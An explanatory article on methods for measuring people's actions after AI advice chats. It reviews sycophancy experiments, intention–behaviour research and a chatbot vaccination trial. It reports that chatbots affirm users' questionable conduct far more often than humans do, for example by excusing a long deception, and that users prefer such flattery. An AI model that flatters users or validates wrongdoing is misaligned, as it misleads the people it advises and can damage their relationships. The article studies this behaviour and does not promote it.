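# How researchers measure what people do after talking with an AI

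## What is the difference between reacting to an AI conversation and acting on it?

People now consult AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about private decisions, like whether to leave a job, see a doctor or make peace with a relative. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers study how these conversations affect people, but most studies measure a response during the chat or within minutes of it, such as a rating, a change of opinion or a plan. Far fewer follow people over the next days and weeks to find out what they did.

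Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister over the care of their mother. She describes the quarrel to a chatbot, which suggests that she apologise for one remark. Ruth says the conversation was helpful. Whether she then apologises is a separate question, and so is whether she would have apologised anyway. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

### How many people ask AI for personal advice

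Conversations like Ruth's are common, though how common depends on what one counts. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

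A broader definition gives a larger number. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 27% of US adult internet users had recently used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Some of this group only wanted entertainment, but 38% had asked for advice on personal matters in the past six months, or about one in ten adult internet users. In the same group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% used them for personal and emotional support, such as talking through relationship problems.

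Even more people use chatbots for health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, and that 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week.

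The share of people who do something looks much larger in surveys, which count anyone who has ever done it, than the share of conversations in company logs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a random sample of a million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Relationships made up 12% of those requests, or about seven in every thousand conversations overall, compared with 27% for health and 26% for careers.

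### Five kinds of evidence

As soon as Ruth closes the chat, a researcher can ask her how it went. Her answer is an *in-chat reaction*, a term that covers anything researchers measure during or right after a conversation that is not an action in the world. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has a typical set of questions. Participants marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with statements such as "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot." Items like this cost little, almost everyone answers them, and they show whether a person found the exchange pleasant, balanced or useful. They are silent on what comes next. Ruth might give top marks to a chatbot that put the whole quarrel down to her sister, and then see no reason to call. (Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*: the AI affirms the user's views or actions whether or not they merit it.)

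The researcher could instead ask whether Ruth plans to apologise. Her answer would be a *stated intention*, which is what a person says she will do or is willing to do. It is closer to the act because it shows which way she is leaning, but it doesn't commit her to anything, and people leave many intentions unfulfilled (the *intention–behaviour gap*). The wording of the question also matters. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of chatbots' feedback styles, asked participants how the chatbot's response had affected their "intention to follow through with your original decision". This asks for both what a person intends and what influenced her. Ruth can report her intention well, but to judge the chat's influence she has to guess what she would have intended without it.

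Two weeks later, the researcher writes again and asks Ruth whether she apologised. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used this design in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They recruited 2,302 UK residents for a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked them straight afterwards to rate the chat and say whether they intended to follow its advice. Two to three weeks later, they asked whether participants had followed it. Answers to this later question are *self-reported behaviour*. Self-reports can cover private actions that nobody records, such as an apology at home. But people may misremember, want to look sensible, or define the action loosely. Ruth may count a friendly text about their mother's prescriptions as an apology, even though her sister may not.

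*Observed behaviour* is action recorded by something other than the person's own account, such as a phone, a booking system or a hospital file. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) matched patients' chatbot logs to their medical records at a large public hospital in China, so the data on prescriptions and tests came from the hospital rather than from anyone's recall. An outcome taken from an existing record in this way is a *log-linked outcome*. But a hospital file misses care that a patient gets at a different clinic, and a phone log can show an eleven-minute call to Ruth's sister but not whether the two made up or argued again.

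The *consequence* of the action, here whether the relationship recovered after the apology, is a fifth kind of evidence, and often the one people care about most. It is also the hardest to get, because even a perfect recording of the apology would not show it. Somebody has to wait and then ask the sister. Consequences also have many causes besides the action, so the conversation has a weaker effect on them than on the action itself. Suppose a chatbot leads six more people in every hundred to apologise, and an apology mends half of the quarrels that would otherwise have continued. Then only three more pairs of sisters in every hundred reconcile, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many participants. Finding no change in the relationship therefore doesn't rule out a real change in behaviour, and counting apologies may not show whether anyone was better off.

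### Why an action after a chat may have another cause

Suppose Ruth does apologise on Sunday, after talking to the chatbot on Thursday. The dates show that the apology followed the chat, but not that the chat caused it. She may have opened the chat because she already felt guilty. Similarly, a man who asks a chatbot how to word his resignation may already have a contract for a new job. A researcher who finds that people who ask about quitting often quit may have learned only that people ask about things they are about to do.

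What people do after talking with an AI may have other causes, and health gives the clearest figures on this. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports from a Gallup survey that one in four US adults use AI for health information, and that more than half of them said they do so before or after seeing a doctor. Many of the visits that follow a chat were therefore probably already scheduled. Researchers could also wrongly blame the chat when people don't see a doctor. Of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not. If these people stay at home after the chat, the price of a visit is a more likely reason than anything the chatbot wrote.

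Logs alone, however many there are, cannot show whether people acted on a conversation or only reacted to it. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts do not show how people acted afterwards, or what the same people would have thought or done without the conversation.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), a guideline from the US drug regulator, says the main purpose of a *control group* is to separate the effects of a treatment from the effects of other things, such as the natural course of the illness, people's expectations and other treatments. Similar things can affect a family quarrel. Tempers cool by themselves, Ruth may expect the talk to help, and an aunt may step in.

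The remedy is *random assignment*. A researcher recruits people who are in the middle of a quarrel and randomly assigns each one to the chatbot or to a control group. People who feel guilty, people who are stubborn and people whose relatives interfere then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. The same is true of traits that nobody thought to measure, which is the advantage over matching people on age, sex or mood. If more people apologise in the chatbot group, by a larger margin than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason. This is called a *randomised controlled trial*. Chen and colleagues ran one with patients who had booked with certain doctors, giving a random half of them access to a chatbot before the visit. A trial can show an effect only across groups. It cannot establish that Ruth herself apologised because of the chat, since nobody can observe her in the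 same week without it.

### Compared with what?

A trial measures the difference between groups, so its result depends as much on the control group as on the chatbot. If the control group gets no AI, the difference includes the combined effects of the chatbot's advice, the attention, and the time people spend thinking about their problem. That is the right comparison for a hospital or a government deciding whether to offer the tool, but it cannot show which of these caused the effect.

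Luettgau and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of advice on a personal problem from the general effect of a friendly chat, so their control group also talked to a chatbot, about hobbies and interests. If participants in Ruth's group apologise more often than people who discussed gardening, company alone is not a good explanation. But the control group did not spend that time thinking about a relative, and that thinking, rather than the advice, may explain the difference.

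Other researchers vary how the chatbot behaves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, assigned people for three weeks to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. All three had the same instructions on tone and format. The neutral version is needed to tell whether a difference in behaviour between the other two groups came from the affirmation, the challenge or both. Comparing chatbots helps developers choose how a product should respond, but it can't show whether people would be better off with no chatbot, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a fourth group without one.

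A leaflet with the same content might have worked as well as the conversation. To find out, researchers have to keep the content the same and remove the exchange. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether talking to an AI shifts people's values, had its control group read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words on the same dilemma, in the same interface, with no box to type in. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) compared three groups, which used a purpose-built AI coach based on negotiation theory, ordinary ChatGPT, or a written handbook. Comparing the coach with ChatGPT shows what the theory and personal tailoring add, while comparing it with the handbook shows what they gain from being interactive. All three groups prepared in some way, so comparing them can't measure the effect of preparing versus not preparing.

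Without the chatbot, Ruth might have called a friend who knows both sisters. In that case, the chatbot's effect is the difference between what happens after she uses it and what would have happened after that call. This is one of the most important comparisons for personal advice, but it is hard to set up because friends differ from one another far more than copies of a chatbot do. In Anthropic's sample of requests for guidance, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources.

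Unlike a patient taking a pill, a person talking with a chatbot helps shape the treatment. If a user admits to a cruel remark, the chatbot is more likely to recommend an apology, so people who receive that advice differ from those who do not, even in a randomised trial. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot therefore measures the effect of being given that chatbot, not the effect of the sentence "you should apologise". *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) proposes randomising which message the user receives at a chosen turn in the chat. This breaks much of the link between what users have typed and what they read next, but some of the problem remains because the same message can mean different things after different histories.

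### Terms for reading the results

If 24 of 100 people in the control group apologise and 30 of 100 in the chatbot group do, the difference is 6 *percentage points* (30% minus 24%). The same difference is also a 25% increase over the control group, which sounds more impressive. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. If the chatbot had no effect, a gap at least this wide, in either direction, would still occur about one time in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, a researcher would need roughly 850 people in each group.

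Scores need a different unit, the *standardised effect size*, or *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. If one group rates its family relationships at 5.2 on a seven-point scale, the other rates them at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1 point, *d* is 0.2. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *d* doesn't show how many people changed, because the same value can result from small changes in everyone's ratings or large changes in a few people's.

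*Preregistration* means that researchers record their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis in a public registry before they see the data. A study of Ruth and her peers could track many outcomes, such as calls, texts, visits and moods. If it tracked twelve unrelated outcomes and there was no true effect on any of them, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance nearly half the time. Without a registered plan, readers can't know that the researchers measured the other eleven. Both Chen and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered their experiments.

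*Attrition* is the loss of participants before the final measurement. It distorts results most when it differs between groups. If people who ignored the chatbot's advice skip the follow-up out of embarrassment, those who remain will make the group look more likely to follow advice than it was. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether attrition differed across their conditions.

A *demand effect* is a change in participants' answers or actions caused by their guesses about what the researchers want. The FDA guideline warns of a similar problem, in which patients who know they are on the active drug may report better results because they expect to benefit. Drug researchers address this by giving some patients a dummy pill. People always know whether they have talked to a chatbot, but they don't need to know that other participants got a different one. Records of what participants do keep wishful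 answers out of the data, but they solve only part of the problem. A participant who senses that the researchers hope for apologies may actually call someone to apologize, and the log will then include a call prompted by the study rather than by the chatbot's advice.

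## What do experiments that stop at stated intentions find?

The best-known experiments on AI advice about personal quarrels end minutes after the conversation, when participants answer questions about what they should do next. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with their users, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants on how this affects people in a conflict. People who got an affirming reply felt less need to apologise than people who got a critical one.

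### How often chatbots side with the user

The researchers gave 11 AI models three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about questionable acts such as faking a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

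That figure is based on differences in percentage points, not relative increases. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the action in 39% of replies and the models in about 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. On the forum posts, the models affirmed 51% of the writers and the human verdict affirmed none. The rates for the advice requests leave out replies that took no clear side. Such replies made up more than half of every model's answers to these requests in the first version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title that October. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so current chatbots may affirm users more or less often.

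A model's affirmation of a user can be hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Most of the human replies came from strangers, and Ruth's friends might take her side more often than strangers would. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion. They leave open whether people close to the user would differ more or less from the models.

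### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first two experiments, participants read one of four dilemmas adapted from the forum and imagined it was their own. In one, a man tells relatives at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read a single reply, chosen at random, which said either that he had been thoughtful and was not in the wrong or that he had been inconsiderate and was in the wrong.

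The researchers also varied the reply's tone in the first experiment and whether they presented it as written by a person or an AI in the second. Neither affected how willing participants were to repair the relationship. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but an affirming reply influenced them just as much when they thought it came from an AI.

The third experiment used real conflicts from participants' lives. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people and screened out the 881 who had never been in a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. They analysed 800 of the rest. Each participant discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified,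 and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to stay polite and could not suggest an action unless the user asked about one. The model therefore had little occasion to advise for or against an apology, so if participants became less willing to apologise, the cause was probably how it treated their actions.

After the reply or the chat, participants in all three experiments rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was "I should apologize for what happened." The second was about taking steps to put things right, and the third was about changing something in themselves to prevent a repeat. The repair score is the average of the three ratings. Participants also answered a separate question about how far they had been in the right.

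The table shows how the affirming groups differed from the critical groups. The values of *d* are calculated from the published confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Participants | Repair score | Approximate *d* for repair | Feeling in the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | −1.45 points (−28%) | −0.92 | +2.04 points (+62%) |
| Imagined conflict, varied author | 801 | −1.03 points (−21%) | −0.62 | +1.53 points (+43%) |
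| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | −0.49 points (−10%) | −0.26 | +1.04 points (+25%) |

The 10% in the last row means that the average score was about 4.5 instead of about 5, not that one person in ten gave up on apologising. The percentage also depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, the same half-point difference would be a fall of about 12%.

The effect in the live chat was about a third as large as in the first experiment. One possible reason is that people know far more about their own quarrels than about ones described in a paragraph, so a chatbot's opinion counts for less. The conflicts also differed. The imagined ones came from posts whose writers forum users had judged to be in the wrong, while the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations for the live chat. And in the imagined experiments, participants wrote a message defending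 or criticising their behaviour before they gave their ratings, which may have hardened their views. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The live-chat result is the better starting point for predicting what real users will do, since those participants at least had a real relationship in mind.

### From "I should" to an apology

All three statements begin with "I should", so they measure a sense of duty more directly than a plan. Ruth could fully agree that she should apologise to her sister and still not intend to do it. The live chat has a further problem, because its screening questions covered whether people had been through a similar conflict but not whether it was still going on. A participant who apologised two years ago may disagree with "I should apologize" because there is nothing left to apologise for.

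The researchers did not observe whether any participant apologised. Neither version of the paper describes a follow-up, and one would have been hard to interpret. At the end of the live-chat session, the researchers told participants whether their AI had been set up to agree or disagree with them, and explained that its stance was not a real judgement. This was meant to undo any harm, but a later survey would have measured the combined effect of the chat and the explanation.

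Reports of the study often treat stated intentions as behavior. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* said sycophantic advice can make people "less likely to apologize". The preprint also said brief conversations shaped "users' behavior". The ratings support only the narrower claim that people who had just been told they were right agreed less strongly that they should make amends than people who had just been told they were wrong.

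The study also collected written messages, which are closer to action than ratings on a scale and take more effort. In the experiments with imagined scenarios, participants wrote at least two sentences to the other person in the story. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of messages in the critical groups contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% in the affirming groups, which is a large gap. But the recipient was fictional and nobody sent anything. The instructions also asked participants to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong". The AI had just answered that question, so some participants may have repeated its verdict. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. In the live-chat experiment, where there was a real person to write to, participants wrote only about their impression of the AI.

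### Why people preferred the AI that agreed with them

Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the live chat, they also trusted the affirming AI more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The "dependence" in the paper's title is based on this last answer, which is also a stated intention, so it is unknown whether anyone came back.

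People still prefer an affirming AI when a neutral one is also available. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat briefly with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging AI, unlabeled and in random order, and then choose the one they would most like to continue with. The affirming AI was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

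Still, people may want some affirmation but not as much as possible. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies to conflicts. The replies ranged from critical through neutral, mildly supportive and flattering to effusive. As they became more affirming, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell. People could therefore trust flattery more than criticism but less than mild support, so an experiment's result may depend on which of these it compares with flattery.

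### What a neutral comparison changes

The choice of comparison matters even more for the repair score. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the other side. They had no neutral AI and no group without a chat, so they could not tell which of the two produced the half-point gap in the live chat. If Ruth would have scored 4.5 without any chat, then the critical AI raised her score to 5 and the affirming AI changed nothing. But if she would have scored 5 anyway, the whole gap came from the affirming AI lowering her score to 4.5.

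The researchers gave the participants' conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found that both endorsed users' actions about as often as the affirming AI had. The affirming AI was therefore similar to the chatbots people already used, and the critical AI was the unusual one. If criticism caused most of the gap between the two conditions, ordinary chatbots had little effect on what people intended to do, and the experiment mainly shows what a more critical chatbot could achieve.

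Ibrahim and colleagues chose a neutral comparison for this reason. They let GPT-4o answer without instructions about whose side to take, then used a second call to the model to remove any validating language. People in their three-week trial had become less satisfied with their social lives, and the researchers suspected that the AI was turning users against the people they quarrelled with. To check, they ran a preregistered test with 1,099 participants, comparing the neutral AI with an affirming one after a single conversation about a conflict. The affirming AI did not make people blame the other person more, or make them less able or willing to see that person's side.

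This result and the *Science* paper's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. If criticism caused most of the effect in the earlier experiments, replacing the critic with a neutral AI would remove most of it.

The two teams also measured different things. Ruth can become more confident in her own behaviour without blaming her sister any more than before. In the *Science* study, the affirming AI's messages were less likely than the critical AI's to bring up the other person's perspective. Ibrahim and colleagues instead asked about the participants' own thinking, and participants may consider the other person's perspective even when the AI doesn't mention it.

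The second test could also have missed a smaller effect. If the researchers split their participants evenly between the two AIs, they had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.17. They would very probably have detected an effect as large as the live-chat effect on repair, but had about a 40% chance of missing an effect half that size.

Neutrality is also hard to achieve. Cheng and colleagues report that when they tried neutral replies, people often read them as quiet agreement. If that happened in the later test, both groups felt affirmed to some degree, which reduced the difference between them. The clearest way to settle this would be to present the three repair statements to people randomly assigned to an affirming AI, a critical AI, a neutral AI or no conversation at all.

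### The case for measuring intentions

Intention measures are popular partly because they are cheap and quick. Cheng and colleagues paid participants $4 for the 20-minute live-chat session, so the 800 people in the analysis cost about $3,200, before platform fees and payments to those screened out. Every participant answers on the day, so there is little attrition. Events outside the chat also affect the answers less than they affect behaviour. Ruth can't apologise this week if her sister doesn't pick up the phone, but she can still say what she thinks she should do. A researcher who mainly wants to know how the conversation changed Ruth's thinking may learn more from her answer than from her phone log.

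Experiments that stop at stated intentions are also safer. Testing whether bad advice does harm requires giving it to someone. A researcher who measures only intentions can expose people to an AI that wrongly takes their side, record their answers and correct the bad advice within the hour. Measuring behaviour would mean leaving some people misled for days, which could damage their relationships. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues limited the live chats to relatively low-stakes conflicts to avoid triggering harmful actions outside the study.

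These experiments cost little to run, so researchers can test several remedies at once. Legislators have proposed warning labels for chatbots, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 2,610 people, using the same live-chat design and repair statements. Everyone talked to the affirming AI, with either no label or one of three banners. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the AI. None of the three clearly changed the repair score (*d* between −0.01 and 0.06). For two of the labels, the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the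 smallest effect that would matter.

A result like this helps researchers decide which labels are worth the money for a longer trial. A label is a weak candidate if it doesn't change what people think they should do. Even if it does, researchers would still need to test whether it changes behaviour, because people often fail to act on their intentions. The missing neutral group makes the label results harder to interpret too, because the warnings had little to undo if the affirming AI had little effect on repair in the first place.

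Screening interventions by stated intention can also reject one that works indirectly. The stronger labels made people say they were less likely to return to the chatbot. Someone who stays away might call a friend instead, and the friend might persuade them to apologise, even though the label didn't change their repair score in the experiment.

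## How often do intentions turn into actions?

Among people who intend to do something for their health, such as exercise or go for a cancer screening, only about half do it. Psychologists had found this by 2002, and their research is the best available guide to how much a change in stated intention affects behavior.

### The theory behind intention questions

Many researchers ask about intentions because of the *theory of planned behaviour*, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. As *The utility of the integrated behavior change model* summarises it, intention is the immediate predictor of behaviour, and it depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure she feels and her *perceived behavioural control*, which is how easy or hard she expects the action to be. Ruth will intend to apologise if she thinks an apology is a good idea, believes her family expects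 one and feels able to make the call. On this theory, a chatbot that improves her opinion of apologising should strengthen her intention and so make an apology more likely.

The theory allows for people who fail to follow through on their intentions, and predicts that people follow through more often when they feel in control. Hagger, Cheung, Ajzen and colleagues tested this prediction in a *meta-analysis* (a study that pools the results of many others). Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe the support for it as mixed, possibly because people misjudge how hard an action will be.

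### Predicting behaviour and changing it

Intentions predict behaviour fairly well. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a 2002 analysis by Sheeran of 422 studies that measured people's intentions and later their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intention therefore accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour (0.53 squared), which psychologists consider a lot. Conner and Norman more recently found a lower average correlation, 0.42, across 465 studies.

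But a correlation compares different people. Those who intend to apologise may always have apologised readily, and might do so whatever they told a researcher. When Conner and Norman looked at studies that took past behaviour into account, the correlation fell to 0.22. A researcher studying chatbots wants to know instead whether Ruth will act differently if a conversation changes her intention. That requires changing the intentions of a randomly chosen group and checking whether it then behaves differently from the rest.

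Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that tried to strengthen people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, the interventions raised intentions by *d* = 0.66 and changed behaviour by *d* = 0.36. If 40 of 100 people would act without an intervention, an effect of 0.36 means that about 54 would act with one.

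This is close to what the correlation would predict. If the correlation of 0.53 existed only because intentions affect behaviour, raising intentions by 0.66 would change behaviour by about 0.35 (0.66 × 0.53). The match may be partly luck, because interventions can also change behaviour in other ways. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments that barely changed intentions (*d* = 0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. If the main 47 also had a similar effect by other means, perhaps by making people more confident, the change in intention may account for only about half of their effect on behaviour.

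A second problem has the opposite effect. Webb and Sheeran included an experiment among the 47 only if it had produced a statistically significant change in intentions. This favours experiments in which chance exaggerated that change, so the true average was probably below 0.66 and the drop from intention to action smaller than the two figures suggest.

### Who makes up the gap

An average doesn't show which people failed to act. Suppose researchers ask 200 people who have quarrelled with a relative whether they intend to apologise, then check a month later whether they did. The numbers in this table are invented, but the labels are the ones psychologists use, as Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015) explain in *Implementation intentions*.

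| | Apologised | Did not apologise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to apologise | 66 (inclined actors) | 54 (inclined abstainers) | 120 |
| Did not intend to apologise | 6 (disinclined actors) | 74 (disinclined abstainers) | 80 |

Of the 60 people whose actions didn't match their intentions, 54 (90%) meant to apologise and didn't. Real studies show the same imbalance, so people who say they won't act are much more likely to do as they say than people who say they will. Prestwich and colleagues report that across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of people who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act did so anyway.

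The pattern depends on how many people have the intention to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 people had meant to apologise, and both groups had apologised at the same rates as in the table, 9 of those 20 would have failed to apologise and about 14 of the other 180 would have apologised. Vaccination trials often recruit reluctant parents, so a fair share of the vaccinations they record may come from parents who had said they were unlikely to go ahead.

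The table also helps estimate what a persuasive chatbot could achieve. If a chatbot moves 20 people from the second row to the first, and they then behave like everyone else in the first row, 11 of them will apologise instead of one or two, which is about 10 extra apologies. The real number could well be smaller, because people who were just persuaded may hold the intention less firmly than people who reached it on their own.

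### Why people don't follow through

The simplest reason people don't act on their intentions is that they forget. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues describe, 70% of the women who had intended to examine their breasts but had not done so said they forgot. People may say they forgot because other explanations are less flattering, but laboratory experiments also show that people can forget intentions quickly. Sheeran and Webb cite one in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot what they had intended to do after a delay of only five seconds, rising to 24% when something else was competing for their attention.

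Other people remember what they intended to do but meet an obstacle. Some actions take several steps, and a person can fail at any of them. Using a condom, for example, requires buying it, carrying it and raising the subject with a partner. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, who may have less time and money to act on their intentions.

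People's intentions can also conflict. In another study, 45% of people who had meant to exercise but didn't said they were too busy. They may still have wanted to exercise that week but put something else first.

Habit can also keep people from acting on an intention, without any decision on their part. If Ruth and her sister have argued on the phone every Sunday for years, her sister's voice may set off the usual argument before Ruth gets to the apology. Webb and Sheeran found that changing people's intentions had less effect on behaviour they performed often and in the same setting.

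Finally, intentions can fade. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted. This is a particular concern for AI experiments that measure intentions minutes after the chat, when participants still remember the chatbot's arguments clearly and have not yet met any obstacles.

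### Plans that link a moment to an action

Psychologists have a simple remedy for some of these failures, called an *if-then plan* or *implementation intention*, which specifies when and how a person will carry out an intention. Ruth, who intends to apologise to her sister, might plan, "If I have finished washing up on Sunday, then I will call my sister and apologise." The plan is supposed to make her more likely to notice the moment when it comes and to let her act without deciding again.

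Prestwich and colleagues describe an experiment that tested the first of these. Half of the participants planned how they would collect a coupon from a nearby room, and the other half planned how they would spend it. In a word-recognition task afterwards, the first group reacted faster to words connected with the route, such as "corridor". In that group, 80% collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others. However, collecting it was a small errand to be done soon, close by and without involving anyone else.

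Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found that planning when, where and how to act had an average effect of *d* = 0.65 on achieving goals across 94 tests. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, later pooled 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were already highly motivated.

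The lowest of those figures is for behaviour. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the average in the larger review was 0.36 for all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. Even these may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. One statistical correction for this *publication bias* left the overall average almost unchanged, at 0.35, but another cut it to 0.15. If-then plans probably help, but much less than the first review suggested.

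A chatbot could easily write such a plan with its user, and this may be a better use of it than more persuasion. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a chatbot's weekly tips on saving energy may have spared students the planning they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Their trial did not test this separately, since the tips also differed in other ways from the messages they were compared with.

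### A chatbot that raised vaccination intentions

Li and colleagues wanted to measure behaviour partly because a chatbot's effect on intentions had faded in an earlier trial. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) reported that trial in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cancer, but as far as the parent knew, the child had not had it. The parents rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to have the child vaccinated within 12 months, and the average was 27.

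About a week after the first survey, a gap meant to reduce demand effects, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups of roughly 324. Two groups talked for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination and given each parent's main reason for holding back. For one of these groups, GPT-4o wrote in its usual style, often with bullet points, and for the other it kept to three sentences per message. A third group spent at least three minutes reading official health information from their own country. The fourth group did neither.

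The table compares each of the first three groups with the group that saw nothing. An odds ratio of 1 means vaccination was equally common in the two groups being compared, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Intention straight after | Intention at 15 days | Intention at 45 days | Odds ratio for reported vaccination by day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official information | +13.5 points | +6.1 | +5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 1.57 (0.82 to 3.03) |
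| Chatbot, usual style | +12.1 points | +3.3 | +3.7 (−0.05 to 7.5) | 1.72 (0.89 to 3.31) |
| Chatbot, short messages | +8.4 points | +3.8 | +3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) | 1.14 (0.56 to 2.29) |

By day 45, the chatbots' gains had shrunk by about two-thirds and Li and colleagues could no longer distinguish them from zero, so they write that the gains did not last. The chatbot in its usual style only narrowly missed having a detectable effect. The official information still had a clear effect, but it was only about 2 points ahead of that chatbot, a difference that could be chance. The trial gives no reason to prefer a chatbot to a good leaflet, and only weak evidence that the leaflet's effect lasts longer.

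Missing answers make the results somewhat less certain. More people dropped out of the chatbot groups before the first measurement, mostly by leaving partway through the session. By day 45, the researchers had intention ratings from 893 of the 1,297 parents and estimated the rest statistically.

The vaccination results are even less certain. No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the comparison group, which saw nothing, and Sehgal and colleagues regard this as the more important finding. But only 82 parents in the trial reported a vaccination by day 45, or about 20 per group. If 7% of the children in the comparison group had been vaccinated, an odds ratio of 1.72 would mean about 11% in the first chatbot group, with a confidence interval from 6% to 20%. The trial could easily have missed an increase large enough to be useful to a health service.

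The study could even have missed an effect of the usual size. The first chatbot raised intentions by *d* = 0.48 immediately after the chat. If the ratio of behaviour change to intention change were the same as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the effect on vaccination would be about *d* = 0.26. Under a standard formula, the odds ratio of 1.72 converts to a *d* of about 0.30, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.66. The results are therefore compatible with both no effect on behaviour and the effect expected from Webb and Sheeran's experiments.

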